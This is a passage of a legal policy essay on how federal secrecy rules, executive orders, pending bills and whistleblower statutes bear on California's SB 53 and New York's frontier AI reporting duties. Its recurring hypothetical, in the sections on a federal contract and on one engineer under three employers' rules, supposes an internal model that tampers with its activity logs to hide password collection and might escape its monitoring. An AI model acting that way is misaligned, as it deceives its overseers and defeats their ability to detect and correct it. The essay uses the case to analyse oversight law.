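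Export controls are easier to apply, because the Commerce Department can impose them quickly on a particular product, as it did on two Anthropic models in June 2026. They restrict sending controlled technology abroad and can also restrict sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States, but a confidential report to state employees who are American citizens involves neither. Commerce's ordinary rules also exempt most unclassified information once someone has made it public, so a company can usually publish a risk report without a license. Export controls are therefore a poor way to stop a company from telling California about a model's dangers, though they suit a government that wants to keep the model's weights from China.

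The "born secret" rule of the Atomic Energy Act reaches further into private work than either of these. A company that tested whether its model could design a nuclear bomb would have to keep the model's correct answers out of its reports, but the rule needn't stop it from disclosing that it ran the test. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, to test its models for nuclear risk. It has published system cards that mention the testing but not the detailed results.

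The government made its main attempt to enforce this rule against a publisher in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the principles of the hydrogen bomb for an article in *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. Its editors asked the Department of Energy to check the technical material. The department replied that the article contained restricted data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

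Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, temporarily blocked the article on March 9 and issued a longer injunction on March 26. Morland had no access to classified documents, and the magazine argued that everything in the article came from public sources. Warren thought the article could still help another country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all."

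The injunction lasted less than six months. In September, while an appeals court was considering it, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had reconstructed much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No appeals court ruled on whether the government can constitutionally apply "born secret" to a private citizen's own deductions.

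Warren relied on a statute that expressly allowed such injunctions. Officials who wanted to stop a company from publishing a general finding about its AI would have no similar statute. Their case would be closer to the one the government lost in 1971, when the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Several justices stressed that Congress had not authorized the order. The *Progressive* case also suggests that an injunction works badly once several people can make the same discovery independently, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the cryptographic weaknesses.

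### What a president can do without Congress

A president can't preempt a state law just by signing an order against it. The Constitution makes itself, federal laws and treaties supreme over state law. An executive order can have the force of law only when it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has granted the president. In 2005 President George W. Bush told state courts to carry out an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners whom the police had not informed of their right to contact their consulate. Texas refused. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Bush could not on his own make the ruling binding on the states.

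Presidents have more power to override state laws in foreign affairs. In the leading case, California had required insurers to disclose details of policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs. President Bill Clinton had agreed with Germany to handle such insurance claims through a voluntary commission. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down the California law by five votes to four because it interfered with the president's policy, even though the agreement did not say that it overrode state law. A future president might promise an ally to keep certain AI capabilities secret and then argue that state reporting duties interfered with that promise. The argument would be weak, because in *Medellín* the Court treated cases like *Garamendi* as a narrow category about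 settling claims with foreign countries.

The main presidential effort against state AI laws so far, Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, rests on uniformity. In the text published in the Federal Register (2025), President Trump objects to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", to state laws that he thinks force ideological bias into models, and to states that regulate beyond their borders. He mentions national security as a reason to win the AI race. Nowhere does he argue that state disclosure laws give away secrets. He gave federal officials several tasks:

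- The attorney general was to set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. It had to include any that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- States with laws on the list would lose some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws.
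- Two White House advisers were to draft legislation for Congress.

A First Amendment challenge could threaten SB 53. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the free speech rights of the social media company X by making it report how it moderated certain kinds of content. An AI developer could similarly object to publishing its views on catastrophic risk. But that right belongs to the developer, so the government could not use it to silence a company that is willing to speak.

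The FCC might also have trouble overriding the state laws, because Congress created it to regulate communications by wire and radio and has given it no clear authority over AI companies' safety reports. Even if it could replace those laws with a federal disclosure standard, companies would still have to make disclosures.

Lawyers advising companies have told them to keep obeying state law. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* notes that the order itself does not override any state requirement. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the order affects a state law only after Commerce identifies and refers the law, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction, which requires meeting a demanding standard.

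The AI company xAI sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit later that month. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), this was the only state law that Trump had singled out in the order. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) noted that the intervention was apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. The department argued that Colorado was compelling discrimination by race, sex and religion in violation of the Equal Protection Clause, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. That argument would not work against a duty to report a deceptive model.

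### Bills in Congress

Congress could override the state laws completely. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that would do much of this for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

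The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *The Great American AI Act* (2026) justifies overriding state laws by calling model development a matter of economic significance and international competitiveness "requiring uniform Federal oversight." It would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but would leave general laws and rules on deployed models in place. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft has its own rules on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification. Many of these rules, including the 15-day deadline for incident reports, closely follow California's SB 53.

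It is unclear whether the preemption section covers internal use. The section defines "development" as what a developer does before deployment, and "deploy" as making a model available for use, without requiring that the user be an outsider. California could argue that a company deploys a model when its own engineers get access, and that the state may therefore still demand internal-use summaries. The preemption section also has no delayed start, while the federal reporting system could take 180 days to set up and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, so for some months a company might not have to file certain reports with either the state or the federal government.

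Obernolte and five colleagues from both parties introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Its stated aim is again to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to the sponsors' summary reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. BillTrack50 says the bill would preempt state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would leave states their consumer protection powers.

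A federal official who wanted to hide the American lead would dislike much of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would make developers report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, which SB 53 does not require. Developers would also send their internal-use summaries to a new under secretary of commerce, and any state attorney general could opt in to receive them. In California, a handful of emergency services staff now receive these summaries. Under the bill, a foreign spy might be able to look for them in dozens of state offices.

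One clause lets a developer that deploys a model under confidentiality obligations "for reasons of security or national security" delay the public release report until it first deploys the model without those obligations. In the meantime, the developer must give the report to the under secretary, but the state attorneys general have no right to that copy. The customer doesn't have to be a government agency, so a company that gave a few banks access to a powerful hacking model under a confidentiality agreement might also qualify.

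The ban on misleading statements would also shrink. SB 53 covers anything a developer says about catastrophic risk, but the FRONTIER Act covers only statements in release reports that the developer knows are inaccurate. A cover story told in an interview would not break the federal rule, though it might still break consumer protection or securities law.

Senators have been working on their own version. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report in September that a draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Those provisions concern safety and federal control, whereas a bill meant to protect secrets would more likely resemble one that Congress passed in 2008.

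### How Congress ended the states' phone-records investigations

On May 11, 2006, *USA Today* reported that the NSA was collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans with help from AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth. Officials in several states wanted to know whether the phone companies had broken privacy rules. New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed phone companies, and two Missouri utility commissioners subpoenaed AT&T. Regulators in Connecticut and Vermont began inquiries. Maine's utilities commission ordered Verizon to affirm under oath that its press releases about its dealings with the NSA were true.

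The Justice Department sued officials in all five states between June and October 2006. It argued that the states had no authority to investigate foreign intelligence work, that federal secrecy laws forbade the companies to answer, and that the answers were state secrets. In Maine, a federal judge stopped the commission from holding Verizon in contempt while the case continued. A judicial panel then sent all five suits to Judge Vaughn Walker in San Francisco, who refused in July 2007 to block the investigations. He did not accept that federal law barred them outright, and he postponed the state secrets question until an appeals court ruled in a related case.

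In July 2008, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which barred states from investigating a communications provider's alleged assistance to an intelligence agency, requiring the provider to disclose it, or punishing the provider for it. The provision also applied to pending cases. Judge Walker upheld it in June 2009 and ruled for the government, and the states never got the information they had sought.

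Even with strong secrecy laws, an active intelligence program and cooperative companies, the federal government went two years without getting a final ruling against the states. It needed a statute aimed at this conflict. An administration that tried to stop California's reporting duties by lawsuit alone might do no better, unless it had already classified the information.

The 2008 law may also protect some AI companies now. Congress defined a communications provider broadly enough to include companies that store or process customers' data by computer, and defined assistance to include almost any kind of help. An AI company that stores its users' conversations and lends a model to the NSA could argue that no state may make it disclose the arrangement. Nobody seems to have tested this argument, and it would be much weaker as a reason to hide what the same model did during the company's own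 programming work.

### The state secrets privilege and Area 51

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of court when disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) that the head of the responsible department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The privilege applies in lawsuits and doesn't cancel a state law or forbid a company to file a report.

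Secrecy could affect cases like California's suit against OpenAI, the subject of the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). If such a case concerned tests run for a federal agency, the agency could ask the judge to exclude the test logs. Without the logs, the state might be unable to prove a violation, even though its law would remain in force.

Workers from the Air Force's secret base near Groom Lake, Nevada, better known as Area 51, were in that position. In 1994, they and the widow of a former colleague sued under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, which requires federal bases to obey both federal and state waste rules. They alleged that crews had burned toxic waste in open pits and that the smoke had made people ill. In one suit they accused the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of failing to inspect the base and publish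 the results. In another they sued the Defense Department over the burning.

The EPA inspected the base after the workers sued, but the government wouldn't release the findings. In 1995 Judge Philip Pro ruled that the law required publication unless the president granted an exemption. The act allowed exemptions for up to a year at a time when the "paramount interest of the United States" required them. On September 29, 1995, Clinton exempted the base only from federal, state or local waste rules that would require the disclosure of classified information to unauthorized people, so the rules on handling the waste still applied. He and later presidents renewed the exemption year after year.

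In January 1998 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against the workers in *Kasza v. Browner*. It held that Clinton's exemption had made their demand for the inspection results moot. It also upheld the dismissal of the suit over the burning, because that suit could not proceed without exposing state secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November. No court ever decided whether the burning had broken the law or harmed anyone, and the workers never obtained an official account of what they had breathed.

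Clinton's exemption lifted only the duty to disclose, so the safety rules still applied. But combined with the privilege, it left nobody outside the government able to enforce them. An AI secrecy law that exempted developers from reporting while still requiring them to follow their safety frameworks could fail in the same way. Clinton could act only because Congress had given him the power. No president has a comparable power over state AI laws, although California's contract clause gives federal agencies something similar for any developer willing to sign a contract with them.

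### The deceptive model again, under a federal contract

Consider again the California developer whose internal model alters its activity logs to hide that it is collecting passwords. Suppose that in January 2027 the company signed a contract to use the model to find flaws in foreign networks for the NSA. The agency has classified what the model can do to those networks, and the contract forbids the company to tell outsiders anything about the model's behavior without the agency's approval.

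An engineer discovers the altered logs on March 1, and the company decides the same day that they meet the definition of a critical safety incident. It asks the NSA for permission to report them, and the agency refuses.

New York's report is due on March 4. California's contract clause has no force there, so the outcome depends on New York's own exceptions and on preemption. If the agency has validly classified the episode, federal law forbids the report. If only the contract's confidentiality term covers it, the company has a weaker excuse, and New York could argue that a business can't escape a state duty by promising a customer that it will ignore that duty.

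The company's report to California is due on March 16. Now the contract and SB 53 strictly conflict, because filing even a one-sentence statement would break the company's promise, so it files nothing. For the same reason, it leaves the episode out of the internal-use summary due on March 31. If it tightens its monitoring in April, it must still publish the change to its framework, but it can redact the explanation. The yearly incident count in January 2028 will be one too low.

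Federal officials would probably know more. The NSA heard about the logs when the company asked for permission, and defense contractors must generally report cyber incidents that affect protected military information within 72 hours. But the NSA is also the model's customer and may not want to stop using it.

A narrower contract that protected only what the model can do to foreign networks would let the company tell California that an internal model had tampered with its logs, and when, without revealing the NSA's work. But the agency has no reason under SB 53 to prefer the narrower contract, because a broad one is just as valid under section 5(d) as long as it strictly conflicts with the act.

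Companies could also abuse the timing, because the legislature didn't require the contract to come before the incident. A company that discovered the logs on March 1 could sign a secrecy agreement on March 10 and claim on March 16 that it was no longer free to report. A court might well reject that as a sham, but only if somebody brought a case.

The state might never know it had a case to bring. A developer that switches to a federal reporting rule must tell the Office of Emergency Services, but one that relies on the contract clause need not tell anyone. The office therefore cannot distinguish a company with a secret contract and a deceptive model from a company with nothing to report. California could close much of this gap by requiring a confidential one-line notice whenever a developer withholds a report under section 5(d), though a federal agency that wanted to hide the contract itself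 would object even to that.

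## What protects employees who warn, and what changes when the information is classified

When a company files nothing, the state may hear about a dangerous model only if an employee speaks up. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the freedom to do so, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there all signed anonymously.

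The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company won't use agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by taking away pay or shares an employee has already earned.
2. It will give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a qualified independent organization.
3. It will let them raise concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
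4. It won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories conceded a good deal to company secrecy. They exempted trade secrets and agreed that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They also agreed that once a company has an adequate anonymous process, its employees should use it before going public. They did not mention classified information.

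The first principle was aimed at agreements like those OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to promise never to disparage the company. William Saunders, another signatory, told a Senate hearing that people who refused to sign would lose all their equity and those who signed couldn't tell anyone they had, according to the San Francisco Public Press. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements. Jacob Hilton credited the company for this but wrote that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", as quoted in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

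Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower award, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company responded to the open letter by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline". But an employee who thinks the company's leaders are the problem has little reason to trust a hotline the company runs.

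Ordinary whistleblower law, including section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, did not help much, because it mainly protects people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks the signatories feared involved none. In June 2024, an OpenAI employee who thought a new model might escape its developers' control could not point to a law that the company was breaking.

### What SB 53 gives employees

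SB 53 addressed this gap by making some safety failures, such as not reporting a critical safety incident, violations of law, and by letting some employees report a danger that violates no law. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, any employee may report a violation of SB 53 to the government under the older section 1102.5, but only a "covered employee" is protected for reporting a catastrophic risk.

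A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Read narrowly, this might mean only the members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks it probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, and perhaps information security staff too. The full text at AGORA gives some support to the broader reading. In the chapter on employees, a theft of model weights is a critical safety incident even if it causes only property damage, whereas a company has to report a theft only if it causes death or injury. People who guard the weights could therefore argue that they manage the risk of such incidents.

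A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things: that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's rules for companies. The employee may take this information to:

- the attorney general, who also runs a whistleblower hotline
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
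- another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem

The list does not include the press, the public, outside evaluators or the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the company's own reports. An employee may still report a violation to the office under section 1102.5, but has no clear right to tell it about a danger that breaks no law. The term "federal authority" is also undefined, and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, thought it unclear whether it includes a member of Congress.

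Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the reporting employee each month on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. LawAI points out two weaknesses. The law does not forbid a company from trying to identify who made a report, which may be easy if only a small team can use the channel. An employee also needs only good faith to use the channel, but must meet the stricter "reasonable cause" standard to sue if the company retaliates.

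The burden of proof favors the employee. An employee who sues must show that the protected warning probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same punishment for legitimate reasons without the warning. This matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and an outsider can't tell who is right.

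A California judge can order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether refusing the order would deter other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. Fines offer much weaker protection. LawAI puts the maximum penalty for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, while a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. The employee's own lawsuit is probably a greater threat to the company than the fine, though Luskin notes that SB 53 doesn't specify back pay or compensatory damages.

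Employees may not know whether their company is a frontier developer, because that depends on how much computing power it used for training, and companies rarely publish that figure. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information.

### The amendments of September 2025

Early drafts of SB 53 protected all employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments made between September 2 and September 5, 2025, limited the new protections to covered employees. A spokesperson for Senator Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes resulted from talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details, and his office wouldn't say who had asked for which change.

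Critics objected to both the smaller group of people covered and the high threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI notes that a covered employee who expected 49 deaths would have no protection for saying so unless the company had also broken a law. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, said an employee would need "a crystal ball". The Public Press found that whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railroads cover contractors and let workers report any safety hazard.

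SB 53 protects some warnings made before harm occurs, contrary to the Public Press's comparison, because a covered employee may report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The four types of critical safety incident, most of which involve harm, help determine which employees are covered but don't limit what those employees may report. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but doesn't have to be right, so Rosenberg's remark overstates the standard of proof.

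Sunny Gandhi, an executive at the advocacy group Encode, defended the narrower version. The California State Assembly lists Encode as one of the bill's sponsors. Gandhi told the Public Press that more people would use these protections unfairly if too many had them, and that the laboratories wanted to protect their trade secrets and avoid being "dragged in public". Wiener emphasized that the law protects warnings about practices that may be legal, which he called "a very bold new step".

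Gandhi's concern about publicity would be a good reason to limit who may receive a warning, and SB 53 already does that by leaving out the press. Protecting contractors as well would have led to more confidential reports to officials, with some added risk of leaks, but would not have given anyone a right to speak in public.

SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity matters more if the government is a customer. Luskin compares such activity to the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful and still harmed people's health. SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic risk would not cover an employee who feared that a lawful military use of a model would kill hundreds of people.

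### New York's law and the federal bill

New York relies on section 740 of its Labor Law rather than special whistleblower rules for AI. That section protects employees who report either a violation of law or what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of deaths, and it also covers former employees and many independent contractors. Workers may report to a supervisor or a public body, which includes state and federal agencies, law enforcement, legislatures and Congress. They must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first, but not if, for example, the danger is imminent. They can win reinstatement and back pay, and punitive damages if the retaliation was willful. Journalists and outside evaluators are not public bodies, so New York doesn't protect disclosures to them either.

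A bill before Congress would set a similar standard. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced with five colleagues from both parties, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the AI industry. They could tell regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress or a responsible person at work that a company had broken federal law or had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to national security, public health or public safety.

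The bill also protects anyone who reports a security lapse that could let a foreign government or a thief acquire advanced AI. This should appeal to people who want more secrecy, because if Chinese intelligence has penetrated the leading laboratories, as Harris and Harris believe, an engineer who knows that a server is unguarded can help protect the laboratories' secrets. SB 53 would protect that engineer only if they could connect the unguarded server to a catastrophic risk or a broken legal duty.

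The remedies would be stronger than California's. A worker would complain to the secretary of labor and could demand a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get reinstatement, double back pay and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

The bill does not mention classified information. It protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, so a worker who gave classified material to a regulator who lacked a clearance would probably have no protection. The bill names no cleared recipient for such material, so workers would have to find a lawful route under other statutes.

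The bill was still in committee as of July 2026, according to PolicySoup's legislative tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons of Delaware offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote, and wrote in August that the proposals were good but still left gaps. By early December, Congress also had three newer bills on frontier AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act, none of which would preempt stronger state laws, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If Congress keeps to that approach, New York's broader protections should survive.

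### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, denying the accusation (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

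The researchers gave different accounts of what led to their dismissals. Korbak had dealt with METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Balesni had worked on an agreement among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. According to his account in Koch, OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left accessible to her, and reported it within minutes.

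OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the three had shared or with whom, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers were careless with company secrets or lost their jobs for doing safety work that the company found inconvenient.

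SB 53 probably would not protect what the three employees describe doing, even if their account is true. All three may well have been covered employees, but METR, a private organization, is not a federal authority or any other recipient on California's list. Opening an email by mistake is not a disclosure. Nothing in the public accounts shows that the three had told an official or a manager about a catastrophic risk or a violation before OpenAI dismissed them. If one of them had, and could show that it contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it had a separate reason.

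Employees may have other legal claims. Luskin notes that California courts also let employees sue over a firing that violates public policy, even if they don't meet SB 53's conditions. If OpenAI's published framework promised access to outside evaluators and the company then obstructed it, that could violate SB 53, and any employee could report it to the state. Grassley's bill would not cover ordinary conversations with METR, because it too protects only disclosures to officials, Congress and people at work.

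The 2024 letter had asked for this missing protection. Two of its four principles would let employees take concerns to an independent organization with relevant expertise. Companies have since brought in such organizations to investigate incidents and review risk reports, but the law still doesn't protect employees who take concerns to them. An evaluator depends on staff to explain what the documents leave out, and staff now know that a company may fire someone over how that conversation went. On October 31, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to continue OpenAI's pause on a new model until independent oversight existed.

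### One engineer under three employers' rules

Federal secrecy changes an employee's position in stages. Suppose an engineer on an AI company's safety team discovers that an internal model has been altering its activity logs, and believes the model could escape its monitoring and attack a power grid. Her managers decide that the tampering does not "materially" increase catastrophic risk, so they report nothing, but she wants to tell someone.

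| Her work | Who may lawfully hear her warning | Remedy if the company punishes her | Criminal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own model | State attorney general, a federal authority, her managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate | Lawsuit in a California court, with a quick order to stop retaliation | Low, unless she takes trade secrets to a rival or publishes them |
| An unclassified Army contract | Congress, an inspector general, congressional auditors, contract officials, law enforcement, a court or grand jury, and company investigators | Complaint to an inspector general, then a federal jury trial if that fails | Low, with the same exception |
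| A classified NSA contract | Director of national intelligence, inspectors general, the agency's head, certain supervisors, and the congressional intelligence committees | Review inside the executive branch, with no express right to sue | Up to ten years in prison for each unlawful disclosure |

At the first stage, she would do best to describe the problem as both a danger and a violation of law. Federal law gives people immunity from trade secret claims if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't mention dangers that break no law. If she tells the attorney general that the company unlawfully failed to report an incident, the immunity should apply. If she says only that the model is dangerous, SB 53 protects her job, but the company might have a better argument that she misused its secrets.

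She would have more protection than an ordinary private employee if her company used the same model to check the Army's software under an unclassified contract, because 10 U.S.C. 4701 covers defense contractors' employees. A similar statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, covers employees of civilian agencies' contractors. Both protect a person who reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, without requiring that 50 people be at risk, and both expressly allow that person to tell a member of Congress.

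An employee whom a federal contractor fires for warning about wrongdoing has three years to file a complaint with the contracting agency's inspector general. The agency's head can then order the company to reinstate her with back pay. If the agency denies relief or takes more than 210 days to decide, she can sue the company in federal court. Procurement rules also forbid confidentiality agreements that stop contractor staff from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators.

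However, if the contract requires the company to keep its staff from telling anyone outside the federal government about the model, SB 53's contract clause might remove her right under that act to go to the state attorney general. At the state level, she would then have only section 1102.5. The federal statutes also protect reports to officials of any "other law enforcement agency", and she could argue that this includes a state attorney general.

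Her position changes most at the third stage, when the customer is the NSA and the model's behavior is classified. Neither contractor statute covers a disclosure that relates to an intelligence agency's activities, or to something an employee discovered while working on such an agency's contract. A separate law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, forbids intelligence contractors to punish staff for lawful disclosures to a short list of people, including disclosures about the same kind of danger to public health or safety. She can still report the altered logs, but only to people inside the classified system or to the intelligence committees. To reach a committee, she may need to go through an inspector general and follow the agency's security instructions.

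Congress left enforcement of this protection to the president and gave contractor staff no express right to sue. An employee who complains of retaliation and loses can ask the intelligence community's inspector general for a panel of three inspectors general under a related section, 50 U.S.C. 3236. The panel can recommend that the agency remedy the retaliation but can't order it to. The agency could also end her career by withdrawing her security clearance. A separate law forbids doing this in retaliation, but since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), courts have been very reluctant to review the reasons for such decisions.

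SB 53 might still help her. It protects covered employees who report to a federal authority, and an inspector general is one. If the inspector general has the necessary clearance, the report breaks no secrecy rule, so state and federal law need not conflict. If her company then fired her, she could try to sue it in a California court for the remedy that federal law doesn't give her. The company would argue that the NSA's work is lawful federal activity and so falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to keep the logs out of court. No court appears to have decided such a case.

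If she took the same information to the state attorney general, she could go to prison. The Espionage Act makes it a crime to willfully give information "relating to the national defense" to someone not entitled to receive it, which includes a state lawyer without a clearance. Her good intentions would not be a defense. In 2017 Reality Winner, a translator for an NSA contractor, mailed a news outlet one classified report about Russian attempts to hack American election systems. The public had good reason to want to know about the hacking, but that was no defense either, and she was sentenced to five years and three months in prison.

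The act does not use the word "classified", so in theory it could cover information that isn't classified. But courts have generally required prosecutors to show that the government itself was closely guarding the information. A private company's own test results are unlikely to meet that requirement, so the engineer faces little risk of an espionage charge at the first stage.

She may not know which stage she is in, because the company might use the same model for its own programming and for the NSA. The broader protections should still apply if she discovered the altered logs during ordinary company work and her warning reveals nothing about the NSA, but they do not apply if she discovered the logs on the NSA project. Her managers and the agency know more about the contract than she does, yet she bears the criminal risk if she guesses wrong. A cautious person would say nothing or go only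 to a cleared official. A written notice identifying which facts are classified and which cleared officials staff may approach would reduce government secrecy very little.

### An air marshal and the meaning of "law"

Much government information is secret but unclassified, and an agency might try to use its own secrecy rule to override a whistleblower law. The Supreme Court considered such an attempt in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015).

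Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal, an armed officer who travels on passenger flights. In July 2003, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) warned its marshals about a possible hijacking plot. A few days later, it sent them an unencrypted text message canceling all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. A supervisor told MacLean that the agency wanted to save money on hotels. MacLean thought this was dangerous and illegal. He complained to the supervisor and the inspector general's office, and when that changed nothing, he told a reporter. Members of Congress objected after the story appeared, and the TSA reversed its decision within 24 hours.

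The agency later learned that MacLean was the source and fired him in 2006. It said he had revealed "sensitive security information", a category of unclassified information that its regulations forbade employees to disclose. MacLean relied on the Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects most federal employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger. The act does not protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" or disclosures of information that an executive order requires to be kept secret for national defense or foreign affairs.

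The Court ruled for MacLean by seven votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that Congress had used "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same act, so "law" alone in the exception meant a statute. Otherwise an agency could escape the act by writing a regulation against disclosure. The aviation security statute didn't forbid the disclosure, because it only told the TSA to write regulations. Roberts accepted that publishing such information could be dangerous, but said Congress or the president would have to fix that. MacLean returned to work in 2015, nine years after losing his job.

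A federal AI tester could rely on this ruling if an agency fired them for revealing a report about a dangerous model and the report carried only an ordinary confidentiality label. Classifying the report under the president's executive order would remove that protection, at least for a disclosure to the press, but the act still lets federal employees take classified information to an inspector general and certain other officials.

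The ruling would do much less for the engineer at a private company. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees, and the Court interpreted that act's wording without establishing a general rule that whistleblower protections override secrecy regulations. A valid federal regulation can preempt a state law such as SB 53. Grassley's bill would be vulnerable in a similar way, because an agency could argue that a disclosure prohibited by its secrecy regulation is not a "lawful act". Congress could prevent this by using the wording that protected MacLean, so that only a statute or proper classification could remove a disclosure from the bill's protection, and by naming cleared officials who may receive classified disclosures.

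## What secrecy has cost in the 2026 federal model reviews and in earlier cases

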